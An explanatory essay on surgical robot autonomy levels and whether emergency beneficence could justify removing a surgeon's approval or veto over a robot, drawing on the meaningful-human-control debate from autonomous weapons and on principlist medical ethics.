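# Whether medical beneficence can justify suspending meaningful human control of a surgical robot in an emergency

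## Surgical robots, levels of autonomy and meaningful human control

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds and moves instruments inside a patient's body. In most operations it copies the movements of a surgeon's hands, but engineers have also built robots that carry out parts of an operation themselves. Suppose a specialist is treating an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery wall, through a thin tube that a robot steers inside the vessel, and the bulge bursts. The specialist has to notice the bleeding, find its source on an X-ray image and decide how to stop it. If the robot's software has already located the leak and computed a way to seal it, the robot could start at once or wait for the specialist to judge the situation. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, asked whether the duty to help the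 patient might sometimes favour starting at once, without human approval or veto.

The case is hypothetical. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that treatment from inside the blood vessels suits a machine better than most surgery does, because it consists of twisting, pushing and pulling a wire or tube under X-ray guidance. But the robots companies have introduced for this work often just move a conventional catheter at an operator's command. The article also describes a more modest use for a robot in a crisis, in which it could take over the suction of blood and free the surgeon for the harder decisions.

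### Teleoperation and the six levels

In teleoperation the surgeon sits at a console, watches an image of the operating site and moves a set of handles, and the robot's arms repeat the movements inside the patient. The machine can shrink the movements and filter out hand tremor. On MicroSure, a robot for repairing small blood vessels and nerve fibres, a large push on a joystick becomes a small movement of the arm, and the surgeon sets the ratio with a foot pedal. The most common teleoperated robot is the da Vinci system. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2025), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, report roughly 6,000 systems in operation and about 8.5 million procedures.

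Ficuciello and colleagues warn that the name "robotic surgery" can mislead, since a teleoperated robot performs no part of the operation on its own. A robot's appearance does not show how autonomous it is either. Surgeons at UC San Diego recently operated on large animals with humanoid robots, which they steered remotely throughout. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* reports that the lag between the surgeon's hand and the robot's response remained a difficulty, as it does in any remote-controlled surgery.

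In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of automation for medical robots, ranging from a machine that only follows commands to one that needs no human. Road vehicles already had defined levels of automation at the time.

| Level | What the robot does | Example in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements, which it may scale down or steady | The da Vinci system in its usual use |
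| 1, robot assistance | Guides or resists the surgeon's hand while the surgeon keeps continuous control | A software boundary that keeps a cutting tool out of a forbidden region |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task that the surgeon has chosen and started | Suturing along a line that the surgeon has indicated |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a strategy, which the surgeon selects or approves | CyberKnife, which plans radiation treatment for the surgeon to review |
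| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and performs an operation under a surgeon's supervision | No agreed example; the proposal compares it to a "robotic resident" |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human | None |

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. A teleoperating surgeon generates and selects the options, uses the robot to execute the chosen one, and monitors the execution. At level 2, the robot executes a whole task without the surgeon's hands on the controls. At level 3, it also generates the options, but the surgeon still selects one. A robot that sealed a burst aneurysm without being asked would also take over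 the selection.

Most robots in use are near the bottom of the scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the United States Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The three at level 3 plan and carry out bone milling, prostate biopsy and hair follicle extraction.

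These placements vary between papers. The scale that Lee and colleagues used has no level 0, so a teleoperated robot counts as level 1, whereas *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* keeps the older numbering and puts most commercial systems at level 0. Bone milling has been placed at three different levels. Ficuciello and colleagues treat the milling robot ROBODOC as level 2, because it executes a task that humans designate. Lee and colleagues put a similar machine, the TSolution One, at level 3, because its software also designs the plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0* calls such milling a level 4 action, since the robot removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. In all three accounts a surgeon supervises the cutting. A level number is thus only a rough guide to how much control a surgeon has. Judging that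 control also requires knowing who planned the action, who approved it and who could have stopped it. This information is often missing. Haltaufderheide and colleagues wanted to sort the ethical literature by level of autonomy but had to rely on indirect signs, because many publications described only loosely what the devices could do.

### The origin of meaningful human control

For levels 1 to 4, Yang and colleagues required that the treating physician be "still in control to a significant extent", but they said little about what such control involves. To fill this gap, Ficuciello and colleagues borrowed the concept of meaningful human control from the debate about autonomous weapons.

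UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the British organisation Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control". Article 36, which works to prevent harm from weapons, was responding to a British minister who had told parliament in March 2013 that weapons would always remain under human control. Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be lawful if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a promise of "human control" rules out very little until whoever makes it explains it, because somebody always sets a few parameters of a mission. The paper listed three requirements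 for each individual attack: the operator must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects; a human must start the attack by a positive action; and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

Ficuciello and colleagues later applied to surgery an example from Article 36's briefing paper *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (November 2013). In the example, a person presses a weapon's fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is part of the process but decides nothing. Article 36 (2015) repeated in a briefing for members of parliament that control has to amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

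Article 36's briefing paper of November 2013 also considers forms of control that don't require a person to approve every act. Some existing weapons search an area for a signal such as the heat of an engine and strike the first object that matches. The commander does not pick that object, but she decides where the weapon searches, and it acts alone only for a short time. Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and the time brief, she can be expected to know what else is at risk there. This matters because the weapon could also match the warm engine of a school bus. A surgeon who marks the line along which a robot will place its stitches has similar control, because she limits where the robot works even though she does not approve each stitch. Article 36 also saw a danger in this form of control, which is that claims of better sensors and programming could persuade people to let machines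 work alone over wider areas and for longer.

The concept was deliberately left open to interpretation. Article 36 (2016) described it as a way to structure a debate rather than settle it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, compared weapons with surgical robots and identified three things human control should achieve in any such field. It should catch the machine's errors before they do damage, or remedy them afterwards. It should prevent gaps in responsibility among the people involved. It should also ensure that a moral agent, meaning a being who can understand and answer for a choice, makes the decisions that affect people's lives and welfare.

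In surgery, meaningful human control means that a person has the time, information and power to judge what the machine does and to change it, so that people remain responsible for the outcome. Philosophers have proposed two more exact conditions, "tracking" and "tracing". Ficuciello and colleagues use the word "meaningful" to exclude arrangements in which a human formally takes part but approves the robot's action without scrutiny. A surgeon who taps "accept" on a plan she has had no time to read is in the same position as the soldier with the fire button.

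### What the surgeon must do at levels 0 to 3

At level 0, the robot's design keeps the surgeon in control. The robot corrects her movements only to bring them closer to what she intended. Because she moves the instruments herself, she has time to see whether the result matches her intention and to react if it does not.

At level 1, however, the robot can work against the surgeon. It usually does this through a virtual fixture, a path or boundary set in software that she feels as resistance in the controls. Some fixtures guide an instrument along a desired path, and others keep it out of a region, such as the tissue around a major vessel. If the surgeon deliberately moves towards such a region and the robot resists, its correction opposes her conscious decision. Ficuciello and colleagues conclude that she must be able to override the correction, and that this option is worth little unless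 she also has the time and information to judge whether to use it.

How much checking a level 1 system requires depends on where its boundary came from. A surgeon who drew the forbidden region herself knows why the robot resists. Other level 1 systems generate the boundary themselves, sometimes after learning from recordings of expert surgeons, and machine learning produces statistical estimates that carry some uncertainty. With these systems, the surgeon has to check more often whether the boundary is in the right place.

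At level 2 the surgeon chooses a task, takes her hands off the controls, watches the robot work and steps in promptly if something goes wrong. Her control is discrete, meaning that she acts at certain moments instead of steering all the time. Ficuciello and colleagues compare two machines at this level. ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, following a plan made from a CT scan. Bone is rigid, so engineers can measure it exactly beforehand and predict how the site will look during cutting. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental machine, has sutured the intestines of pigs. Intestine stretches, slips and shifts with breathing and blood flow, so STAR follows markers in the tissue with a camera and adjusts its plan as the tissue deforms.

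Someone supervising ROBODOC mainly has to confirm that the robot's work matches the plan. STAR's plan changes as the tissue does, so its supervisor must judge both the change in the tissue and the robot's response. She needs to look more often and understand more of what she sees. Other soft tissue can be more difficult. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* lists breathing, the shifting of organs in the middle of the chest and the closeness of the great vessels among the reasons autonomous functions will probably come late to chest surgery.

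At level 3, the robot offers one or more strategies and the surgeon selects or approves one, which gives her the new task of assessing proposals. To do that competently, according to Ficuciello and colleagues, she has to understand the reasons for each strategy, compare their merits and decide in time. CyberKnife's plan is ready before treatment starts, so the surgeon has a chance to study it. A strategy generated during an operation leaves her less time, and if it came from a learning system, she may be unable to see why it was proposed. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that such robots may need explanation modules, software that explains the reasons for a proposal in terms a surgeon can follow. They expect the difficulty to grow if robots one day learn from strategies that other robots generated. At present the training data record what human surgeons did, so a surgeon has some hope of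 recognising the reasoning.

Ficuciello and colleagues sum up these differences as the what, the where and the how of autonomy: which task the robot performs, in what kind of tissue, and with which capabilities, including learned ones. The levels of Yang's scale mostly reflect the task, but the burden on the surgeon also depends on the tissue and the robot's capabilities, so it can differ widely between two robots at the same level. Lee and colleagues likewise do not regard their own scale as a full classification of risk, since risk depends on the procedure. *The robotic PIANO*, a recent review of robotic training and human factors, applies this idea by calling on developers to declare, for each automated function, the conditions under which it works, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands control back, who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it.

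### The duties behind the demand for control

The discussion draws on two duties from medical ethics, beneficence (to act for the patient's good) and non-maleficence (not to harm the patient). Ficuciello and colleagues appeal to beneficence when they argue for automation in microsurgery, the repair of vessels and nerves so small that the work strains the limits of the human hand. Few surgeons can do it, and an ageing population with more diabetes and vascular disease needs more of it. They appeal to non-maleficence when they call for training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's actions or proposals over one's own judgement. A surgeon with this bias may have full formal control of the robot but fail to exercise it.

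Robots have no moral duties, and nobody can sensibly blame or punish them, so people must bear the duties for a robot's actions. An accountability chain is the linked set of people and organizations who had these duties and must answer for the result. In surgery, it includes the surgeon, other medical staff, the hospital, the insurer, and the engineers and companies that designed and built the robot.

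Responsibility along this chain can be prospective or retrospective. Prospective responsibility covers what a person ought to do or attend to before and during the work, including the surgeon's tasks at levels 0 to 3. It sets the standard for retrospective responsibility, which is what the person must answer for after harm has occurred. On Ficuciello and colleagues' account, a surgeon whose robot tears the bowel while suturing may be responsible if she failed to supervise it as she should have and proper supervision might have averted the tear. She can rebut the charge by showing that she did what control required of her, and attention may then turn to others in the chain.

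Beneficence and human control can conflict even outside emergencies. Some hope that automated microsurgery will let less experienced surgeons offer operations that only a few experts perform today. But whoever supervises a robot joining two tiny, slippery vessels has to recognise when it is going wrong, and perhaps finish the job by hand. If only an expert microsurgeon can do that, the robot makes the operation available to few additional patients. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether special training in supervision could ease this conflict, but they leave the question open.

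## The proposal to let a robot act without the surgeon's approval

Training might produce more surgeons who can supervise a robot, but even an expert needs time to read and judge the robot's plan, and in an emergency the patient may be losing blood during that time. Ficuciello and colleagues discuss this problem in one paragraph near the end of their account of human control. Up to that point they accept Yang and colleagues' requirement of significant human control, but here they ask whether beneficence sometimes counts against it.

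### From approval to veto to neither

Approval power is the surgeon's power to decide whether the robot may begin an action. She needs enough time and data to judge the robot's plan, or her approval is only a formality. Requiring her approval protects the patient from bad plans but also delays good ones. If a robot can plan and act faster than any person, the patient loses some of the benefit of that speed whenever the robot has to wait for an informed decision.

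Ficuciello and colleagues therefore consider reversing the default. The robot would start its own strategy without the surgeon's approval unless she vetoed it within a short time.

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes the Probot, a prostate robot that engineers at Imperial College London developed in 1991. Once positioned, it cut away cone-shaped pieces of tissue by itself while the surgeon held an emergency stop. This passive role made surgeons uneasy and created demand for systems that gave them more to do. The surgeon would have an even smaller role in the arrangement that Ficuciello and colleagues consider, because the robot would also choose the strategy and when to begin.

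Finally, they ask whether some emergencies might justify removing the surgeon's veto as well, so that the robot selects a strategy and carries it out unconditionally. Their example is severe spontaneous bleeding, as from an aneurysm. The first task is to stabilise the patient with an endovascular intervention, which reaches the damage through the blood vessels, and a robot might do this faster than a surgeon. Removing the veto in an emergency would reverse present practice with ROBODOC and CyberKnife, which carry out their plans without human interruption unless an emergency leads a person to step in.

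The paper cites no robot or clinical study for the bleeding example and gives no estimate of the time a robot would save. It also does not specify where the patient is when the bleeding starts. If the robot's catheter is already inside the artery, waiting for the surgeon's decision may cause most of the delay. But if an ambulance brings the patient in, the staff must first take images and insert a catheter into a vessel, and a surgeon could use some of that time to examine the robot's plan.

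### The premises of the argument

Ficuciello and colleagues do not set out their reasoning formally, and parts of it are implicit. A complete version needs four empirical premises and two moral ones:

1. In some emergencies, the patient's outcome depends on how soon somebody completes a specific, limited task. (Empirical)
2. A robot can recognise such an emergency, and can plan and carry out the task faster than a surgeon. (Empirical)
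3. The robot does the task well enough, and raises false alarms rarely enough, that its speed leaves patients better off overall. (Empirical)
4. Keeping the surgeon's approval or veto would cancel much of that benefit. (Empirical)
5. Beneficence gives doctors and hospitals a reason to choose the arrangement likely to leave patients better off. (Moral)
6. In these emergencies, that reason outweighs the duty to keep the robot under meaningful human control. (Moral)

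Conclusion: in these emergencies, the robot may plan and carry out the task with neither approval nor veto.

The paper comes closest to stating the premises about urgency and speed. Its closing discussion touches on the quality of the robot's work and suggests that comparisons of human and robot performance might one day justify this kind of autonomy. But Ficuciello and colleagues also note that future robots might perform procedures no human can, which would leave no human results for comparison. They think this could happen with very small instruments inside the blood vessels, which is close to their own example of aneurysm repair. Specialists already repair aneurysms, though, so a comparison is possible in that case. The paper does not discuss false alarms, even though it has the robot identify the emergency as well as deal with it.

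The premise that a veto would cancel much of the benefit is weaker than it seems. Requiring approval always delays the robot, but a veto delays it only if the robot waits to see whether the surgeon objects. If it starts at once and she can stop it at any moment, the patient loses nothing unless she uses that power. Speed is therefore a reason to replace approval with a veto, but not yet a reason to abolish the veto. Abolishing it would require evidence that hurried surgeons stop the robot wrongly more often than rightly, or that halting halfway, with a vessel partly sealed, is more dangerous than finishing, and Ficuciello and colleagues claim neither.

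They could reply that a veto is little use when there is very little time to use it. A surgeon with a few seconds to assess an unfamiliar strategy can only guess, so replacing approval with a veto may already give up meaningful human control as they define it, although the paper describes the veto as a reduced form of such control. But a veto can be useful even to a surgeon who cannot assess the strategy, because she may see, for instance, that the patient is not bleeding at all.

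The moral premise about beneficence is hard to dispute, and the authors had already relied on it in their case for automating microsurgery. People are likely to disagree about whether it outweighs the duty to keep the robot under human control. The paper raises the possibility that the two duties are incompatible in an emergency, but it does not argue that beneficence should take priority.

### How firmly the authors propose it

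Ficuciello and colleagues put the idea most strongly in their introduction, where they say they will argue that "one may have to give up" meaningful human control in some emergencies. They are more cautious in the paragraph that presents the idea, where they call its questions "more speculative" than the rest of their discussion and describe the bleeding aneurysm only as a candidate case. Their closing discussion refers to a "more remote possibility" that one might wish to allow in "some designated emergency situations". The word "designated" implies that somebody decides in advance which emergencies qualify, but they do not say whether this would be the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or a regulator.

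The authors' later work does not consistently include the exception. Tamburrini, the philosopher among them, wrote about surgical robots again two years later with Daniele Amoroso. The two repeat the surgeon's duties at levels 1 to 3 almost unchanged but leave out the emergency exception. They call robots at level 4 technologically distant and those at level 5 science fiction.

*Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, a 2024 handbook chapter by Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, gives emergencies more prominence than the 2019 paper, which discussed them only briefly and gave microsurgery as the main reason for extending autonomy. The chapter's abstract names both emergency surgery and microsurgery as drivers of autonomy beyond the current state of the art, and adds that they point to possible tensions between preserving meaningful human control and the goals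 of beneficence. This is a weaker claim than that one should give way to the other, and the abstract does not specify which should.

The handbook's editors, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), also describe the chapter in moderate terms. Their *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* presents it as a study of what helps and what limits accountability in robotic surgery, and it too mentions "possible tensions". The editors count speed among the threats to human control, because a system may process data faster than a person can responsibly intervene. But they also warn against overrating control, since a more independent system can be safer if it is faster and more accurate than people.

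### A new level between 3 and 4

Ficuciello and colleagues call their new category restricted unconditional autonomy. The robot may plan and carry out a strategy without waiting for a human (hence "unconditional"), but only for quite limited subtasks and never for a whole operation (hence "restricted"). They place the category between levels 3 and 4 of Yang's scale and note that no robot has reached it yet, though they consider it technologically closer than levels 4 and 5.

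The new level's place on the scale is odd if one reads the scale as a measure of human control. At level 4, a surgeon supervises the robot throughout and can intervene, but she can do neither at the new level, which ranks lower. This happens because the scale combines how much of the operation the robot performs with how closely a human oversees it.

| Level | What the robot performs | Who approves the action | Who can stop it |
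|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One task | The surgeon, by choosing the task | The surgeon |
| 3 | A task for which it has also drawn up the strategy | The surgeon | The surgeon |
| Restricted unconditional autonomy | A limited subtask | Nobody | Nobody |
| 4 | A whole operation | The robot decides under a surgeon's supervision | The supervising surgeon |
| 5 | A whole operation | Nobody | Nobody |

From level 2 to level 4, the robot does more of the work while a surgeon supervises, and at level 5 it does the same amount of work as at level 4 but without supervision. Restricted unconditional autonomy combines a task as small as those at level 2 with the lack of oversight at level 5, so no single level describes it. Yang and colleagues offered their levels as one possible framework to stimulate discussion, so there is nothing wrong with amending it. But placing restricted unconditional autonomy below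 level 4 could mislead, because a hospital that permitted everything below that level would be permitting a robot that nobody can stop.

A scale that measures only oversight would avoid this problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini use such a scale for weapons, adapted from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It ranks the ways a human and a program can share the selection and attack of targets. At the last three levels, the program first needs a human's approval for each attack, then attacks unless a human overrides it, and finally attacks with no further human involvement. These levels match the three steps of the surgical argument. On such a scale, restricted unconditional autonomy would come last, however small the task.

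A robot that may only seal a leak in one vessel can do less damage than one that may perform a whole operation. But this protection depends on limits that somebody set beforehand, and it does not help if the robot makes a mistake within them. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept some exceptions of this sort for weapons, such as defences that automatically shoot at incoming missiles. They regard an exception as compatible with meaningful human control if there is international agreement on it and human control still achieves the aims they set for it. The surgical proposal goes further, because it accepts that meaningful human control may have to be given up.

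### A surgeon who is too slow, cut off or absent

In the bleeding example, the surgeon could act but would take longer than the robot. A robot might also have to act alone because a remote surgeon has lost contact with it, or because there is no surgeon. In all three cases the robot acts without anyone's approval, but the loss of control differs.

When the surgeon is in the room, she loses the chance to approve or veto the robot's action. She may know things that the robot's sensors do not register, such as that a sudden change on the X-ray image appeared because the patient moved. Only in this case, of the three, do people deliberately give up available control for speed, so it depends most heavily on the moral premise that beneficence outweighs control. It also best suits a limited subtask, because the surgeon can take over once the robot has stopped the bleeding. She could keep some control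 by deciding before the operation which vessel the robot may seal and on what signs, but she could not reconsider that decision once the bleeding began.

In remote surgery, the surgeon operates on a distant patient through a communications link, which can fail because of a power cut, a lost transmission, deliberate jamming or a cyberattack. International law protects the radio frequencies that medical systems use, but this will not stop an armed group from jamming them. O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues argue in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* that if the link fails, being able to activate autonomous features would be most useful, so that the operation could continue and the patient survive. They add that switching to autonomous operation could cause its own problems if the computer makes an error.

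When the link fails, the surgeon loses control before the robot does anything by itself. Keeping the robot still would not restore her control, and it might be dangerous in the middle of an operation. She could have approved a plan for such a failure while she was still in charge, but she could not change it in response to what happens afterwards. Finishing an operation may also require much more than one limited subtask, in which case restricted unconditional autonomy would not be enough.

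Once the surgeon can no longer reach the robot, either someone beside the patient must activate the autonomous mode or the robot must switch to it automatically. If the switch is automatic, an attacker could trigger it by jamming the signal. O'Sullivan and colleagues separately warn that attackers might feed an autonomous robot false sensor data.

Remote surgery for the battlefield has so far relied on a human operator. DARPA, the American military research agency, funded the Trauma Pod for critically wounded soldiers out of reach of a combat hospital. Yip and Das explain that its robots take X-ray images, deliver supplies and change instruments at the surgeon's spoken command. The surgeon operates from a distance. If the Trauma Pod lost its link to the surgeon, it would still have a robotic assistant, but nobody would be operating.

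If no surgeon is available even at a distance, nobody gives up surgical control when the robot acts in an emergency. O'Sullivan and colleagues mention remote research stations, battlefields and long space flights. The alternative to the robot may then be no operation, which is much easier to improve on than surgery by a competent surgeon. They suggest that it may be permissible to use surgical robots where no human could safely go, even if the robots are less capable than other settings would require. Some human control could remain, since the people who sent the robot chose what it may do and a crew member could press a stop button, but nobody present could judge the surgery.

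A limited subtask such as sealing a vessel is less useful to an astronaut months away from Earth than to a wounded soldier whom a helicopter can take to a hospital. Sealing the vessel gains time to reach the hospital, but the astronaut may need the robot to complete the operation. The astronaut's case is also the one in which the moral objection to acting without a surgeon is weakest.

### The argument from access

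Yip and Das give a different reason for wanting robots that operate alone. They observe that surgical quality varies widely between experts and novices and between large cities and remote communities, and that overworked surgeons make more mistakes. A fully autonomous robot could make care more consistent, and health services could place it where there are few surgeons. This argument concerns a shortage of surgeons rather than the lack of time in an emergency, and it also supports autonomy over whole operations, including routine ones.

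Ficuciello and colleagues treat this as an ethical argument for levels 4 and 5, based on beneficence and distributive justice (the fair distribution of care). They doubt that it would work in practice. Fully autonomous robots might be so expensive that only wealthy patients could use them, along with people who cannot get ordinary surgery, such as astronauts and soldiers wounded in enemy territory. Access would then remain unequal, and few patients would benefit.

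This objection rests on a guess about future prices, as its authors acknowledge. It also doesn't weaken the case for the astronaut and the soldier, whom its authors identify as the people who might still get such a robot. For everyone else, the objection is reasonable. A remote community that cannot attract a surgeon may not be able to pay for a complex machine and the engineers who maintain it. The emergency argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't assume that the robot would widen access to surgery. A robot that seals aneurysms in a well-equipped hospital could save some patients even if no other hospital could afford one.

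Ficuciello and colleagues also set levels 4 and 5 aside because ethical analysis of such distant machines would be purely speculative. Their own proposal is somewhat speculative too, since no robot with restricted unconditional autonomy exists. Their defence is that robots are likely to perform a limited subtask autonomously sooner than a whole operation.

Yip and Das thought full autonomy unlikely in the near future and cautioned that the aim of automation is not to remove the human from the surgical team. They found supervised autonomy most promising, in which the robot moves precisely while the surgeon oversees it and steps in when necessary. In comparing humans and robots, they credited humans with good judgement and the ability to adapt and improvise, and listed "no judgement" among the disadvantages of robots. A surgeon may need those abilities when an artery bursts unexpectedly, so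 on their assessment an emergency could also be a reason to keep her in control.

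## Whether the duty to help can outweigh the duty to keep control

Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether a patient's need for fast help could justify giving up meaningful human control, but they do not explain how to weigh the two duties. Some moral theories make the weighing unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, John Stuart Mill held that actions are right in proportion to the happiness they promote and that every other duty rests on this principle. A follower of Mill would suspend human control whenever that did more good than harm, but someone who thought human control an absolute duty would never suspend it, even to save patients' lives.

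The best-known method in medical ethics comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which uses four principles: respect for autonomy (the patient's right to decide), beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. None ranks above the others. Each is a prima facie duty, which means that it binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Tomlinson's *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress* discusses the book's example of a doctor who has promised her son a trip to the library and then faces a life-or-death emergency that only she can handle. She is right to stay at the hospital, but the promise still has some moral weight, and breaking it distresses her.

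Suspending human control of a surgical robot to save a bleeding patient is harder to justify than missing a promised trip to the library. Most people have a fair idea of how much the trip matters. Human control of robots is not one of the four principles of medical ethics, and its importance depends on what it protects.

### The duty of rescue

Beauchamp, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, reports an influential view of when one person must help another. The duty holds if:

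- the other person risks significant loss of, or damage to, a basic interest;
- the helper's action is necessary, alone or together with other people's, to prevent this;
- the action is likely to prevent it; and
- the action does not bring significant risks, costs or burdens for the helper, and the expected benefit outweighs any burden it does bring.

A patient with a burst aneurysm clearly meets the first condition, since her life is in danger. Whether the robot's help is necessary depends on how quickly the surgeon could seal the leak herself, and whether it is likely to work depends on the robot. The condition about burdens is easy to meet, because the helper is the surgeon or the hospital, and letting a robot act is a small burden on them when a life is at stake.

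The duty of rescue requires people to help only when helping wouldn't demand excessive sacrifice from them. This condition counts only the rescuer's losses, so it is easy to meet when a robot operates alone and the patient bears most of the risk of a mistake. The duty can therefore show that the surgeon must help, but not that she must let the robot act without her. To show that, someone has to compare the robot's risks to the patient with those of the alternatives.

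Philosophers disagree about whether people have a general duty to help others. Bernard Gert argued that morality forbids causing harm, but that helping is only an ideal unless a person's role requires it. This dispute makes little difference in the operating room, because even on Gert's view a surgeon has a duty to help her patient. The robot has no such duty, so if it acts without a human to approve or veto its actions, the duty of rescue is carried out mainly by the people who decided beforehand what it may do.

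### The conditions for overriding a duty

Beauchamp and Childress recognised that critics might find the weighing of duties too intuitive. In the fourth edition of their book (1994), they listed five conditions for letting one norm override another, which Tomlinson quotes. The table applies these conditions to the bleeding aneurysm, with separate entries for the surgeon's approval and her veto because the results differ.

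| Condition | If the surgeon loses only her approval | If she also loses her veto |
|---|---|---|
| There are better reasons to act on the overriding norm than on the infringed one | Undecided | Undecided |
| The goal has a realistic prospect of success | Depends on the robot's record | Depends on the robot's record |
| No morally preferable alternative is available | Depends on whether she could have approved a plan beforehand | Fails if the robot could start at once and still let her stop it |
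| The infringement is the least that will achieve the goal | Met if the robot performs only the urgent task | Fails unless her power to stop the robot would itself defeat the goal |
| The agent tries to minimise the bad effects | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation, which must also cover errors nobody can stop |

Showing a realistic prospect of success requires evidence about this particular task. Results from other operations are a poor substitute, because a robot that stitches intestine well may be no good at sealing an artery. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite a warning that the benefits of surgical robots must be judged separately for each field of surgery. They also cite commentators who found little robust evidence that even today's robot-assisted surgery, with a surgeon at the controls, is better than keyhole or open surgery.

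Looking for a better alternative raises a difficulty that Ficuciello and colleagues do not discuss. If the robot is already inside the artery when the aneurysm bursts, the surgeon was probably treating that aneurysm and knew it might burst, so she could have approved an emergency plan for that vessel beforehand. If the bleeding is a complete surprise, the robot is probably not in place, and she has some time to read its plan. The exception is most needed in cases between these two, such as when the robot is treating one vessel and another bursts, or when the aneurysm bursts in a way the approved plan did not cover. In those cases, the robot is also more likely to encounter something its designers did not foresee.

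Whether approval in advance counts as meaningful control depends on how much the surgeon leaves open, since she cannot know exactly what will happen. If she approves a plan to seal one known vessel in response to a specific sign, the robot has few choices to make. Approving a plan to "stop any bleeding" would be close to approving unconditional autonomy, because it leaves nearly every choice to the robot.

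The requirement of least infringement counts heavily against removing the surgeon's veto, since a stop button causes no delay unless she presses it. The same requirement also limits what the robot should do alone. If it could slow the bleeding with a step the surgeon can reverse, such as inflating a small balloon in the vessel, and then wait for her decision about the permanent repair, it should do so.

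The last condition assumes that the person overriding the duty is present and can limit the damage as she does so. When a robot acts unconditionally, no such person is in charge, so the hospital and the manufacturer would have to plan in advance how to limit the damage. They could make sure that the robot immediately reports what it has done and that somebody in the room can take over.

### What the conditions leave undecided

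Tomlinson objects that these conditions do not do what Beauchamp and Childress intend. One condition is that there are better reasons to act on one norm than on the other, but that is the question the conditions are supposed to help answer. The other four help people find the course of action that infringes their norms least. Meeting all four shows that the conflict is real, but not which duty should take priority.

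Tomlinson illustrates this with Beauchamp and Childress's argument against compulsory HIV tests before marriage, which several American states required for a time. They argued that the tests found few cases that voluntary testing would miss, and that counselling protected spouses better. If that is right, nobody has to choose between a couple's freedom and a spouse's health. But where a choice is unavoidable, Tomlinson finds that they give a verdict without arguing for it. In one of their cases, a patient does not want to hear the result of his HIV test, and his ignorance may endanger his sexual partners. They conclude in a single sentence that telling him was justified.

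Much of the disagreement about the aneurysm can be resolved in the same way as the disagreement about compulsory tests was. If the surgeon can approve a narrow plan beforehand, or let the robot start while she keeps a stop button, the patient gets fast help and the surgeon keeps some control. Tomlinson's objection applies to the remaining cases, in which every form of control would take time that the patient does not have.

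*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that weighing principles always involves an appeal to human goods and evils, and that Beauchamp and Childress's approach lacks the theory of the good this requires. Even if a full theory is unnecessary, anyone weighing control against a patient's life, which is plainly a good, has to know what good control brings.

### Three reasons to want human control

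Control may matter because it makes surgery safer. A surgeon who checks the robot's plan can catch a mistake before it hurts the patient. If this is the only reason for control, the conflict between control and beneficence largely disappears, because both serve the patient's welfare. Whether the exception is justified then depends on whether patients, including those the robot injures through false alarms, can be expected to do better when it acts without approval. If they can, beneficence overrides no duty, because there is no duty to keep a safety measure that makes patients less safe.

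A second reason for keeping control is accountability. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) trace the principle to the debate on weapons, where it meant that humans, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions and "thus morally responsible" for them. Ficuciello and colleagues also justify control mainly on grounds of accountability. On this view, even a robot that outperforms every surgeon could be objectionable, because if a patient died, there might be nobody who could fairly be held responsible.

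The case for letting a robot act without the surgeon's approval in an emergency depends on whether someone else can answer for what it does. If the hospital that enabled the emergency mode and the company that built it can fairly do so, losing the surgeon's approval matters less, because it was only one way of securing accountability. If nobody can, the patient's survival has to be weighed against a responsibility gap. For a single patient, survival seems clearly more important, since a dead patient gains nothing from somebody being accountable. But accountability also protects later patients, because people who expect to answer for a machine have a reason to find and fix its faults. The emergency mode is programmed in advance for all the patients who will meet its criteria, so any responsibility gap would recur each time the mode went wrong.

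The third possibility is that patients are owed a human decision for its own sake, whatever its effect on safety or accountability. Article 36, quoted by Ficuciello and colleagues, calls control over weapons and responsibility for their use fundamental to "the protection of the human person". Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise want a moral agent to make the decisions that affect people's lives and welfare. If patients are owed this, a woman whose life is saved by a robot without any human decision is still wronged, however well the robot performs.

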